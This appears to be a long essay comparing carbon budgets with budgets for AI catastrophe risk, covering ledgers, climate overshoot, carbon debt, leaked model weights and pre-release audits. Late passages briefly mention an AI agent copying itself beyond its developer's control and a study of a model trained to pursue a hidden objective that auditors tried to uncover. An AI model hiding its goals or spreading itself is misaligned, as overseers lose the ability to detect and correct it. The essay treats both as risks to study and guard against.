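Suppose a government accepts a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over a decade, and AI developers create a risk of 1 percent a year. The budget corresponds to an H of 0.105, and each year uses about 0.01. After five years without a catastrophe, the government could calculate the remaining budget in two ways.

Under a fixed ledger, the government counts all the risk since the start of the decade. The first five years used 0.050 of the 0.105 budget, so 0.055 is left, about half. Under a restarted ledger, the government reasons that those years are over and everyone survived, so it has the full 0.105 again for the next ten years.

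If the government planned from the outset to restart its ledger after five safe years, it was never really limiting the risk to 10 percent. Five years at 1 percent and then another full budget give a total risk of 14.4 percent. Frequent restarts make the total much larger. Here is the chance of getting through a century if the world uses up the whole 10 percent budget before each restart:

| How often the budget restarts | Chance of surviving a century |
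|---|---|
| Never | 90% |
| Every 50 years | 81% |
| Every 25 years | 66% |
| Every 10 years | 35% |
| Every year | 0.003% |

A 10 percent budget that restarts every year caps the hazard at 10 percent a year. The length of the period matters as much as the size of the budget, and governments could choose a short period without anyone noticing how much risk it permitted.

This question does not come up for CO2, because every tonne emitted causes some warming. If the world emits half of the remaining 130 GtCO2, the planet warms by about 0.03 °C, and that warming is still there at the start of the next period. By contrast, a year of AI risk that ends without a catastrophe may have no lasting effect, unless the danger itself continues, as it does when a company has published a dangerous model's weights.

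The carbon budget can seem to refill, as it did during 2025, but only because scientists revise their estimates. The CO2 emitted that year was still in the air, oceans, plants and soils.

### What survival changes

The critic is right about the next decision. The chance of surviving next year depends on next year's hazard, and a gamble that has already ended well can no longer hurt anyone. A patient who has safely had three operations should not refuse a fourth because they have "used up" their risk, provided the earlier ones did no lasting damage.

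But surviving does not make any new risk worth taking either. Suppose the government accepted a risk of 1 percent a year for ten years because that was long enough to finish the dangerous work it considered worthwhile. After five safe years, it has five years of that work left, with a total risk of 4.9 percent. If it refilled the budget to 10 percent, it could also approve projects it had rejected at the start. Unless those projects have changed, having survived is no reason to approve them.

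This is hard to see in the cinema example because each trip stands alone. If driving to one film is worth the risk, driving to the next probably is too, and the driver never had a risk budget to restore. Developing advanced AI is more like one long project with an end. Someone who weighs costs and benefits as the critic recommends would plan the whole project at the start, and surviving the first half would not be a reason to expand it.

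The fixed ledger works poorly when a project overruns. Suppose that after ten years the budget is nearly gone, and developers need two more years, at a 1 percent risk per year, to reach a point where the danger ends. At the start, a twelve-year plan would have carried a risk of 11.4 percent, over the limit. Now finishing carries a risk of only about 2 percent. Stopping could be more dangerous than continuing if it left a dangerous model in use or let a more careless country finish first. A government might therefore be right to reject the twelve-year plan at the start and also right to finish the work later.

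Developers would know this, which is the best reason for a government to bind itself in advance. The risk from two more years will nearly always look small compared with the risk from the ten already spent. If developers ask for and get five two-year extensions, the project takes twenty years and its total risk is 18 percent, even though no single extension added more than 2 percent. A developer who expects extensions also has less reason to finish on time or to spend money on safety early.

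Fairness is also an argument for the fixed ledger. If voters agreed to a 10 percent risk for the whole project, a government that resets the ledger after five years exposes them to more risk than they agreed to. They might accept a new total if asked, but five lucky years without a catastrophe don't mean they have accepted one.

A fixed ledger does not have to be deaf to evidence. Suppose the government charged developers 1 percent a year for five years, and then better tests showed that the true risk had been 0.1 percent. It should correct the past entries, so that those years used 0.005 of the budget instead of 0.050, and about 95 percent of the budget would be left. This is nearly as much as a restarted ledger would give, but the reason is that the developers were safer than the government thought. (A quiet five years would not show this by itself.)

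Corrections can also go the other way. If the tests showed that the risk had been 3 percent a year, the developers would have used an H of 0.152, nearly one and a half times the whole budget. A restarted ledger would record no risk for those five years because everyone survived them. The critic could fairly say that the past risk no longer matters in itself. But the same tests show that the next five years will also carry a risk of 3 percent a year unless the developers change something, so the government would have good reason to stop them or require changes.

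Britain's Climate Change Act has a rule of this sort for carbon. Ministers can alter a budget that Parliament has set only if there have been significant changes affecting the basis on which it was set, and they cannot alter it once the budget period has ended. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to restore a developer's risk budget just because no catastrophe occurred, but correct it if new evidence changed the estimate of the risk taken. It would need strict standards of evidence, because every developer would benefit from a finding that its past risk had been low.

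A regulator would probably need both kinds of accounts. It would use an estimate of the coming year's hazard to decide what developers may do next, and a record of all the risk taken since the start to tell the public whether it is keeping its promise.

### Many players and one world

SquirrelInHell also argued that a budget is needed because people who take risks with the world impose them on others. In Russian roulette, the player weighs their own life against the prize. But if a thousand people each accept a single 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world for an enormous personal gain, there is a 63 percent chance that it will be destroyed, even though each of them might be right that the gamble is good for them.

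This is a strong argument for a common limit, and the critic's advice to weigh costs and benefits does not rebut it, because each person would leave out most of the costs. But the argument does not show that the limit must be a fixed total, since an annual ceiling on everyone's combined hazard would also stop the thousand people from gambling at once.

Whether the limit should be tradable is a separate question, and the commenters on *Risk contracts* were mostly unconvinced. One joked that financiers would create heavily leveraged "subprime asteroid extinction risk contracts" and then protect their investments by lobbying governments to stop funding research that reduced the threat from asteroids. The underlying problem is real, because anyone who owns many risk permits loses money when the world becomes safer and fewer people need them.

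Another commenter had assumed that the market would work out how risky each activity was, but a market in risk permits would only set the price of a unit of risk. Somebody else would have to estimate how many units a project needs, just as inspectors in a carbon market have to find out how many tonnes of CO2 a factory emits. If buyers made the estimates themselves, the market would favour the most overconfident. Suppose two companies want to start the same dangerous project, and one estimates the risk at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. The second company would need a tenth as many permits and could outbid the first for each of them, although it might simply have thought less carefully about what could go wrong.

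Outside assessors would reduce this problem without solving it. SquirrelInHell pointed out that rocket engineers use calculated failure rates to decide how many backup components to fit, and thought any calculation would be better than treating extinction risk as taboo and non-negotiable. A commenter replied by citing Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 despite having Nobel laureates among its partners and sophisticated risk models. The commenter argued that when a model sets the price of risk, people take less of the risk it covers and often more of the risk it leaves out. Rockets are also an easier case, because engineers can test the parts many times, which nobody can do with an AI takeover.

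Nor could people find out the chance of extinction by betting on it. One commenter offered to bet at any odds that humanity would still exist in ten years. Another asked for $1,000 now and promised to repay $1,000.01 in ten years. The first pointed out that this was a loan. A bet on extinction can only work if the pessimist gets the money first, because nobody would be left to collect it afterwards. *Secondary Risk Markets*, another forum post, describes its idea as "half-baked" and starts from ordinary risks to bystanders. Governments often make people show that they could compensate those they harm, for example by making drivers buy insurance, but compensation is impossible when the harm is the end of the world.

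### Ord on risk that has to keep falling

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wants humanity to treat its total risk as a non-renewable resource, considers the same question over a much longer period. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How can we save the world?* (2021), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, the same as the chance of dying in a single round of Russian roulette. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of getting through seven centuries, one for each of the critic's seven rounds, would be 28 percent.

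Ord said that at a risk of one in six per century, humanity would last about six centuries on average. The critic is right that survivors have their whole future ahead of them, but if the hazard has not changed, the average length of that future is the same as before. Survivors of the first century could expect about six more centuries, and so could survivors of the second.

Ord would not be satisfied with cutting the risk to 1 percent a century either. At that rate, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, far fewer than the 2,000 or so it has already survived. He said the risk has to keep coming "down and down and down". Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, made the same point with a risk of 1 percent a year, which society might tolerate for one year but not indefinitely. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 percent.

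Ord does think that a long enough record of survival is evidence about the level of risk. In a Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice*, he argued that natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, must be below about 1 in 1,000 a century, because humanity has survived them for so many centuries. If they had been 1 percent a century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been about 1 in 500 million.

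An obvious objection is that only survivors can look back, so they will always find a record without an extinction. On Clearer Thinking, Ord answered it by pointing to other species, which typically last about 10,000 centuries. He also said that if every asteroid impact on Earth wiped out all life, people would never find a crater here, but they could still study asteroids by counting craters on the Moon. His best guess for all natural risks together is about 1 in 10,000 a century.

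None of this evidence covers new dangers. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century, and advanced AI is newer still. Ord mentioned President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war. Ord thought this might be too high, but he doubted that humanity could get through a hundred centuries like the twentieth without at least one very serious global catastrophe.

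A budget that restarts can still allow long survival if each new budget is sufficiently smaller than the last. Suppose the world accepts a 10 percent risk in the first decade, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third, and keeps halving it. The chance of surviving every decade, however many there are, is about 81 percent. If the world instead accepts 10 percent every decade, the chance of surviving just one century is 35 percent.

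A hazard that falls every decade can still bring the chance of long-term survival down to zero. Suppose H is 0.105 in the first decade, 0.105/2 in the second, 0.105/3 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving is 73 percent after a century and 36 percent after 100,000 years, and it approaches zero because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Even if AI developers kept the total risk during takeoff very low, the hazard from AI would still have to keep falling afterwards, fast enough for its sum to stay finite.

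## Going over the limit in climate and in AI

Warming will probably pass 1.5 °C within a few years, and governments are now planning for overshoot, which means passing a limit while intending or hoping to return below it. A regulator with an AI risk budget would also have to decide what to do when developers exceed it, but could use little from the climate plans, because most of them depend on removing CO2 from the air.

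### Where warming stands

Human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and should pass 1.5 °C in about four years, according to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*. Measured temperatures, which include natural swings, may pass that level sooner. In May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization gave a 75 percent chance that average warming for 2026 to 2030 would exceed 1.5 °C, as Climate Centre reported.

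In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world could no longer meet the limit without a substantial overshoot. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at around 1.7 to 1.8 °C in the middle of the century and then declines, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP gives that scenario a two-in-three chance of keeping the peak within that range and about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, in the summary that Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints. Countries have not promised anything close to the cuts it requires:

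| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for UNEP's best remaining scenario | 18% | 45% |
| Countries' new pledges, if they keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Pledges for 2035 fall short of the new 1.5 °C path by 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They would have fallen short of last year's path, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, by 25 billion. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's report, warns that the smaller gap is no sign of progress. The gap shrank because past delays put the older path out of reach, and the new path has a higher peak. An AI regulator could make the same change without announcing it, by replacing a risk target that developers had missed with one that they could still meet.

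### What it costs to come back

The IPCC estimates that lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would require removing about 220 GtCO2 from the air, a little over five years of current emissions. This estimate applies the TCRE, the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted, in reverse. UNEP gave a similar figure in 2025, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*.

UNEP's best remaining scenario relies on removing roughly 320 GtCO2 this century. At the IPCC's rate, that would lower the temperature by only about 0.15 °C, but the scenario needs a drop of 0.2 to 0.3 °C. The difference is probably because the scenario has two-in-three odds of staying below its estimated peak but only even odds of returning to the limit. Methane cuts would also provide some of the cooling.

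Planting trees is the main way people remove CO2 today. A 2024 assessment, *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, put the total at about 2 GtCO2 a year, nearly all of it from forests. But PBS reported that UNEP thinks tree planting could lower the temperature by a tenth of a degree at most. Any further cooling would have to come from newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air.

These methods remove only about 2 million tonnes a year so far, according to *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would take about 110,000 years. Even if the industry grew a thousandfold, it would take 110 years, assuming none of the removal was needed to offset emissions from aircraft, cement or farming. Argus Media reports that UNEP doubts removal could lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of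 a degree this century, even with optimistic growth.

The amount of CO2 that people would have to remove is also very uncertain. Schleussner and colleagues studied a scenario that reaches net zero CO2 in 2060. On the best estimate, warming in this scenario peaks close to 1.5 °C and no removal is needed afterwards. They ran the scenario through a simple climate model 2,237 times, each time with a different plausible response of the climate to emissions, and calculated how much CO2 people would have to remove to be at 1.5 °C in 2100. The middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 400 GtCO2. So a plan that seems to need no removal has about a one-in-four chance of needing more than 400 GtCO2, which is over nine years of current emissions.

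Schleussner and colleagues recommend building the capacity to remove several hundred GtCO2 as a hedge in case the climate turns out more sensitive than expected. A government that has already counted on that capacity to justify higher emissions no longer has the hedge.

### What returns and what does not

Removing CO2 would slowly lower the planet's average temperature. Schleussner and colleagues associate reaching net zero for all greenhouse gases with cooling of 0.03 to 0.04 °C per decade. At that rate, a fall from 1.75 to 1.5 °C of warming would take about 70 years. Local climates might not follow the average. In one of their two climate models, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a time during the overshoot and then warmed again, because ocean currents respond slowly.

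Sea level would keep rising for centuries. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that seas will rise by about 80 cm by 2300 even without an overshoot, and that every 100 years spent above 1.5 °C will add about 40 cm. In the worst cases, the rise could be about three times as large. Gradually lowering the temperature would avoid about 40 cm of the rise expected if the world stayed at its peak temperature.

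Species that go extinct while temperatures are over the limit are lost for good, and the risk to the survivors lasts. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* (Meyer, Bentley and colleagues, 2022) modelled more than 30,000 species in a scenario that temporarily passes 2 °C, and found that the risk would arrive suddenly but decrease only gradually. Deaths in heatwaves during the overshoot are also permanent losses, and Schleussner and colleagues expect most of the harm to fall on poor countries.

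According to *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions*, experiments with climate models suggest that many aspects of climate change are largely reversible if the world does not cross certain thresholds. This doesn't contradict the sea-level estimates, since the paper also lists the slow response of parts of the climate system, such as frozen soils and the deep ocean, as a drawback of overshoot. A temporary overshoot is therefore better than a permanent one but worse than staying within the limit.

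### Charging countries for overshoot

In *Operationalizing the net-negative carbon economy* (2021), Johannes Bednar and colleagues proposed treating CO2 emitted beyond the budget as a debt. Emitters would be legally required to remove the same amount later and to pay interest until they did. If the interest were $10 a year for each tonne, a company that waited 30 years would pay $300 per tonne on top of the cost of removal. Bednar and colleagues found that charging interest would lead companies to cut emissions sooner and start removal earlier.

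Charging interest for every year that the CO2 remains in the air is also fairer than charging a single fee, because seas rise further the longer the planet stays above 1.5 °C. However, interest would not compensate for extinctions, and it depends on the debtor still existing in 30 years. Bednar and colleagues intend the interest partly to cover the risk of default.

Countries first need a way to decide who owes what. In 2025, Setu Pelz and colleagues proposed measuring each region's debt by how far its emissions up to net zero will exceed its fair share of the 1.5 °C budget. The size of the debt therefore depends on which sharing rule is used, and the choice of rule is disputed. If removal cost $200 a tonne, removing the 150 GtCO2 that the United States owes under equal shares since 1990 would cost $30 trillion, or about a year of American economic output. Schleussner and colleagues leave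 open who should pay for removal capacity, and no treaty settles it.

Despite these difficulties, the idea of a carbon debt makes sense, because the CO2 is still in the air, removing it does some good, and both the debtors and the people they owe will probably still be around.

### Two ways to exceed an AI risk budget

Developers could exceed an AI risk budget without causing a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a government sets a 10 percent budget for a decade, or an H of 0.105. Suppose new evidence shows after three years that developers have already run up an H of 0.2, or a risk of about 18 percent, but nothing has gone wrong. There may be no damage to repair and, unlike with excess carbon dioxide, nothing to remove from the air.

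The developers also cannot bring the total back under the limit. Even if they shut down every model for the remaining seven years, H would stay at 0.2, because a hazard rate cannot go below zero. Returning from a climate overshoot is possible because net emissions can go below zero. While the total is still under the limit, a developer can make up for exceeding a monthly ceiling, since a month at 2 percent followed by a month at zero adds the same H as two months at 1 percent.

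A budget that covered every threat to humanity would allow some offsets. AI that helped make better vaccines, for example, might lower pandemic risk enough to compensate for some of the risk from AI. But the offsets would be limited too. If all other threats together had an H of 0.001 a year, eliminating them for a century would save 0.1. Three AI companies at 1 percent a month each would use that up in less than four months.

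If the catastrophe happens, there may be no government to demand repayment, no court to order it and no company to pay. The catastrophe could happen even if every developer had stayed within the budget, since a 10 percent limit allows a one-in-ten chance of it. A 50 percent carbon budget can also fail, but people would then measure the extra warming, adapt to it and argue about who should pay.

Exceeding the carbon budget is certain to do some damage, which grows with the size and length of the overshoot, and people can watch it happen. An AI developer that exceeds its risk budget does either no lasting damage or an unlimited amount, and nobody may know that it has gone over until the catastrophe happens.

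In both climate and AI, exceeding the limit is no reason to stop reducing the risk. Warming of 1.8 °C is worse than 1.6 °C, so further emissions still do harm after warming passes 1.5 °C. Likewise, if an AI regulator finds that it has exceeded its budget, cutting next month's hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worth as much as it was before.

This applies to catastrophes that end human control or kill nearly everyone. But if an AI-assisted cyberattack killed a few thousand people, courts would still be open and victims' families could sue. Penalties work for disasters of that size, and the threat of penalties may make companies more careful in general.

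### Hazards that stay in the world

Some AI risks persist after the activity that created them stops. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those people had already downloaded. LLaMA was far too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the weights of a dangerous model leaked in the same way, the hazard would continue even if the company that built it closed down.

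The comparison with carbon is strongest here. The copies are like CO2 in the air, and the hazard rate they cause is like the temperature. A company that stops publishing models does not lower the hazard from those already published, just as reaching net zero does not cool the planet.

How long the danger lasts then matters more than how large it is in any month. Consider a model that adds 0.02 percent a month to the hazard rate:

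| What happens to the model | Total H it adds |
|---|---|
| The company runs it for a year and then deletes it | 0.0024 |
| The company publishes it, and its danger halves every two years | about 0.007 |
| The company publishes it, and it stays as dangerous for ten years | 0.024 |
| The company publishes it, and it stays as dangerous forever | No limit |

The danger could halve because people fix the software the model knows how to attack, or because defenders get better models. In that case the weights are more like methane, which breaks down, than like CO2. If the model's knowledge would help someone make a biological virus, the danger might last much longer.

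A regulator could count all of a published model's future hazard against the budget on the day of publication. This would be much closer to carbon accounting than a monthly risk estimate, since a country that burns a tonne of coal records all the CO2 at once, although it will warm the planet for centuries. It would also reflect how serious it is to publish a dangerous model. Under a rule that counts only the coming month, publishing the model in the table uses 0.0002 of the budget, the same as running it privately.

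Debt also makes more sense here, because the hazard is still present, the company that published the model is known, and the people at risk are alive to be repaid. A regulator could charge the company a yearly fee for as long as the hazard lasted, like the interest that Bednar and colleagues propose, and spend the money on defences. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order could screen more of their customers, which would make every copy of the model less useful to a terrorist. This would not remove the copies, so it is more like building a sea wall than removing CO2. But it could lower the hazard rate, and some defences would also protect people from other models.

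The comparison is weak because the risks from published models don't add up the way tonnes of CO2 do. Ten published models with similar abilities are not ten times as dangerous as one, because an attacker needs only one of them. The hazard depends mostly on the most dangerous model that anyone can download, and each release can raise that level but not lower it. The first company to publish a model of a given ability would therefore use up most of the budget, and later companies could publish similar models while using very little more. If the regulator counts none of the risk against the later companies, they share the benefits of openness without using any of the budget. If it divides the risk among all the companies, it needs a rule for doing so.

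Published weights are also valuable. Researchers outside the big companies use them to study how models work, including how to make them safe, and the weights let people use AI without depending on a few firms. Models that cannot contribute to a catastrophe need not be withheld. But because a company cannot withdraw published weights, the tests before publication should be much stricter than those before a release it can withdraw.

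Like published weights, an AI agent that copies itself to computers its developer does not control creates a lasting hazard. A published method for training dangerous models cheaply would be even harder to withdraw, because people can remember it.

### Checks before the act

Threatening to punish a company afterwards will not prevent an AI catastrophe that nobody could compensate for. The owners of a company that causes an AI takeover would already lose their money, their freedom and perhaps their lives. Anyone who goes ahead despite that must think the risk is small, or that a rival will take it anyway, and the threat of a fine would not change either belief.

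Regulators can still fine a company that took too much risk but avoided a catastrophe. To do so, someone must estimate the risk, and if they can do that afterward, they can usually do it beforehand. Checking first also catches honest mistakes. If one in 50 training runs produced a model with a hidden flaw, and each flawed model had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, the average risk would be 1 percent a run. Inspectors who caught four out of five flawed models before anyone used them would reduce it to 0.2 percent.

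In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well inspectors can catch flaws by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The result is encouraging, although the experiment covered a single model with a planted flaw, and a more capable model might hide its objectives better. It also suggests that checks are of little use unless inspectors have more access than a customer does.

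Checks can also stop safe projects. If the inspectors wrongly rejected one safe run in ten, they would block about 5 of the 49 safe runs in this example. For most products, that would be too many. When the risk is a 1 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control, blocking those runs is well worth it, provided a less careful developer does not do the work instead.

### A margin below the limit

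An AI developer cannot make up for going over the limit later, as a borrower can by repaying a debt. A regulator should therefore aim well below its true limit, by an amount that depends on how wrong its estimates could be. If the risk might be three times as high as the assessors think, a government that wants to keep H below 0.105 should stop development when its estimate of H reaches 0.035. At an estimated risk of 0.3 percent a month, that would allow less than a year of development instead of almost three.

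A margin also covers the risk that accumulates while developers wind down. They cannot reduce their hazard to zero on the day the budget runs out, because they need time to withdraw models, secure the weights and move customers to something safer. If this took three months at 0.5 percent a month, the regulator would need to keep 0.015 in reserve. Climate planners face a similar problem with existing power stations, which will emit CO2 for years unless someone closes them early.

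The 1.5 °C limit has worked as a safety margin. Governments also promised in Paris to stay well below 2 °C, so the world can miss the lower limit and still try to meet the higher one. But politicians can easily use up a margin. They had ten years' warning that the world was heading for 1.5 °C, and most of their countries kept emitting at about the same rate. A margin in an AI budget would help only if reaching it triggered an automatic response, such as a ban on new training runs, and even then governments could repeal the ban.

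### Borrowing from safety work that does not exist yet

Relying on future carbon removal lets a government postpone emissions cuts. Common Dreams' *With Planet Set to Overshoot 1.5°C Threshold, Emissions Must Still Be Cut* reported that a UNEP author warned against treating carbon removal as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The AI equivalent would be a company that takes too much risk this year and promises to make up for it with better safety research next year. This would be worse than the climate case, because carbon removal in 2060 would take out CO2 that people emit today, but safety research in 2028 could not protect anyone from a model trained in 2027 unless that model was still in use.

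There is still a serious argument for using some of the risk budget early. Researchers may need capable models to learn how to control them, much as engineers learn about bridges by testing real materials under load. Stronger models could also do some of the safety research. A developer that refused all early risk might reach the most dangerous step without useful tools.

Whether this is right depends on how likely the tools are to work. For example, the remaining steps to advanced AI might carry an H of 0.2, or a risk of 18 percent. A company could build an extra model now, adding an H of 0.03, to develop safety tools that would halve the hazard of the remaining steps. If the tools worked, the total H would fall to 0.13 and the risk to about 12 percent. If they failed, the risk would rise to about 21 percent. Building the extra model would lower the overall risk only if the tools had more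 than roughly a 30 percent chance of working.

Early AI risk that produces working safety tools is more like the emissions from building a wind farm than like emissions that carbon removal is supposed to reverse later. Making the steel and concrete for a wind farm emits CO2, but the turbines usually save more than that within about a year. Working safety tools similarly reduce risks that nobody has taken yet, whereas carbon removal makes up for CO2 already emitted.

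Going over the limit in AI resembles relying on carbon removal when a company commits to the later steps before it has the tools. Gan's "learn, then replay" plan does the safety research first. A company that commits first, and tells its investors that the stronger model will arrive on schedule because safety research will have caught up, is relying on unproven research, as governments relied on an industry that barely existed when they planned to remove CO2. The two cases may look identical at the start, since both companies build the extra model and promise that it will help.

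A regulator could tell them apart by refusing to give credit in advance. The company would have to count the full 0.03 against its budget when it built the extra model, and assessors would keep the hazard of the later steps at 0.2 until tests showed that the tools worked. If the tools worked, the company would gain room to continue; otherwise it would have to stop, and the world would have taken a 3 percent risk for nothing. The companies most confident in their future tools should object least to this rule, but they would also have the most to lose if the tools failed, so the regulator would have to run the tests itself.
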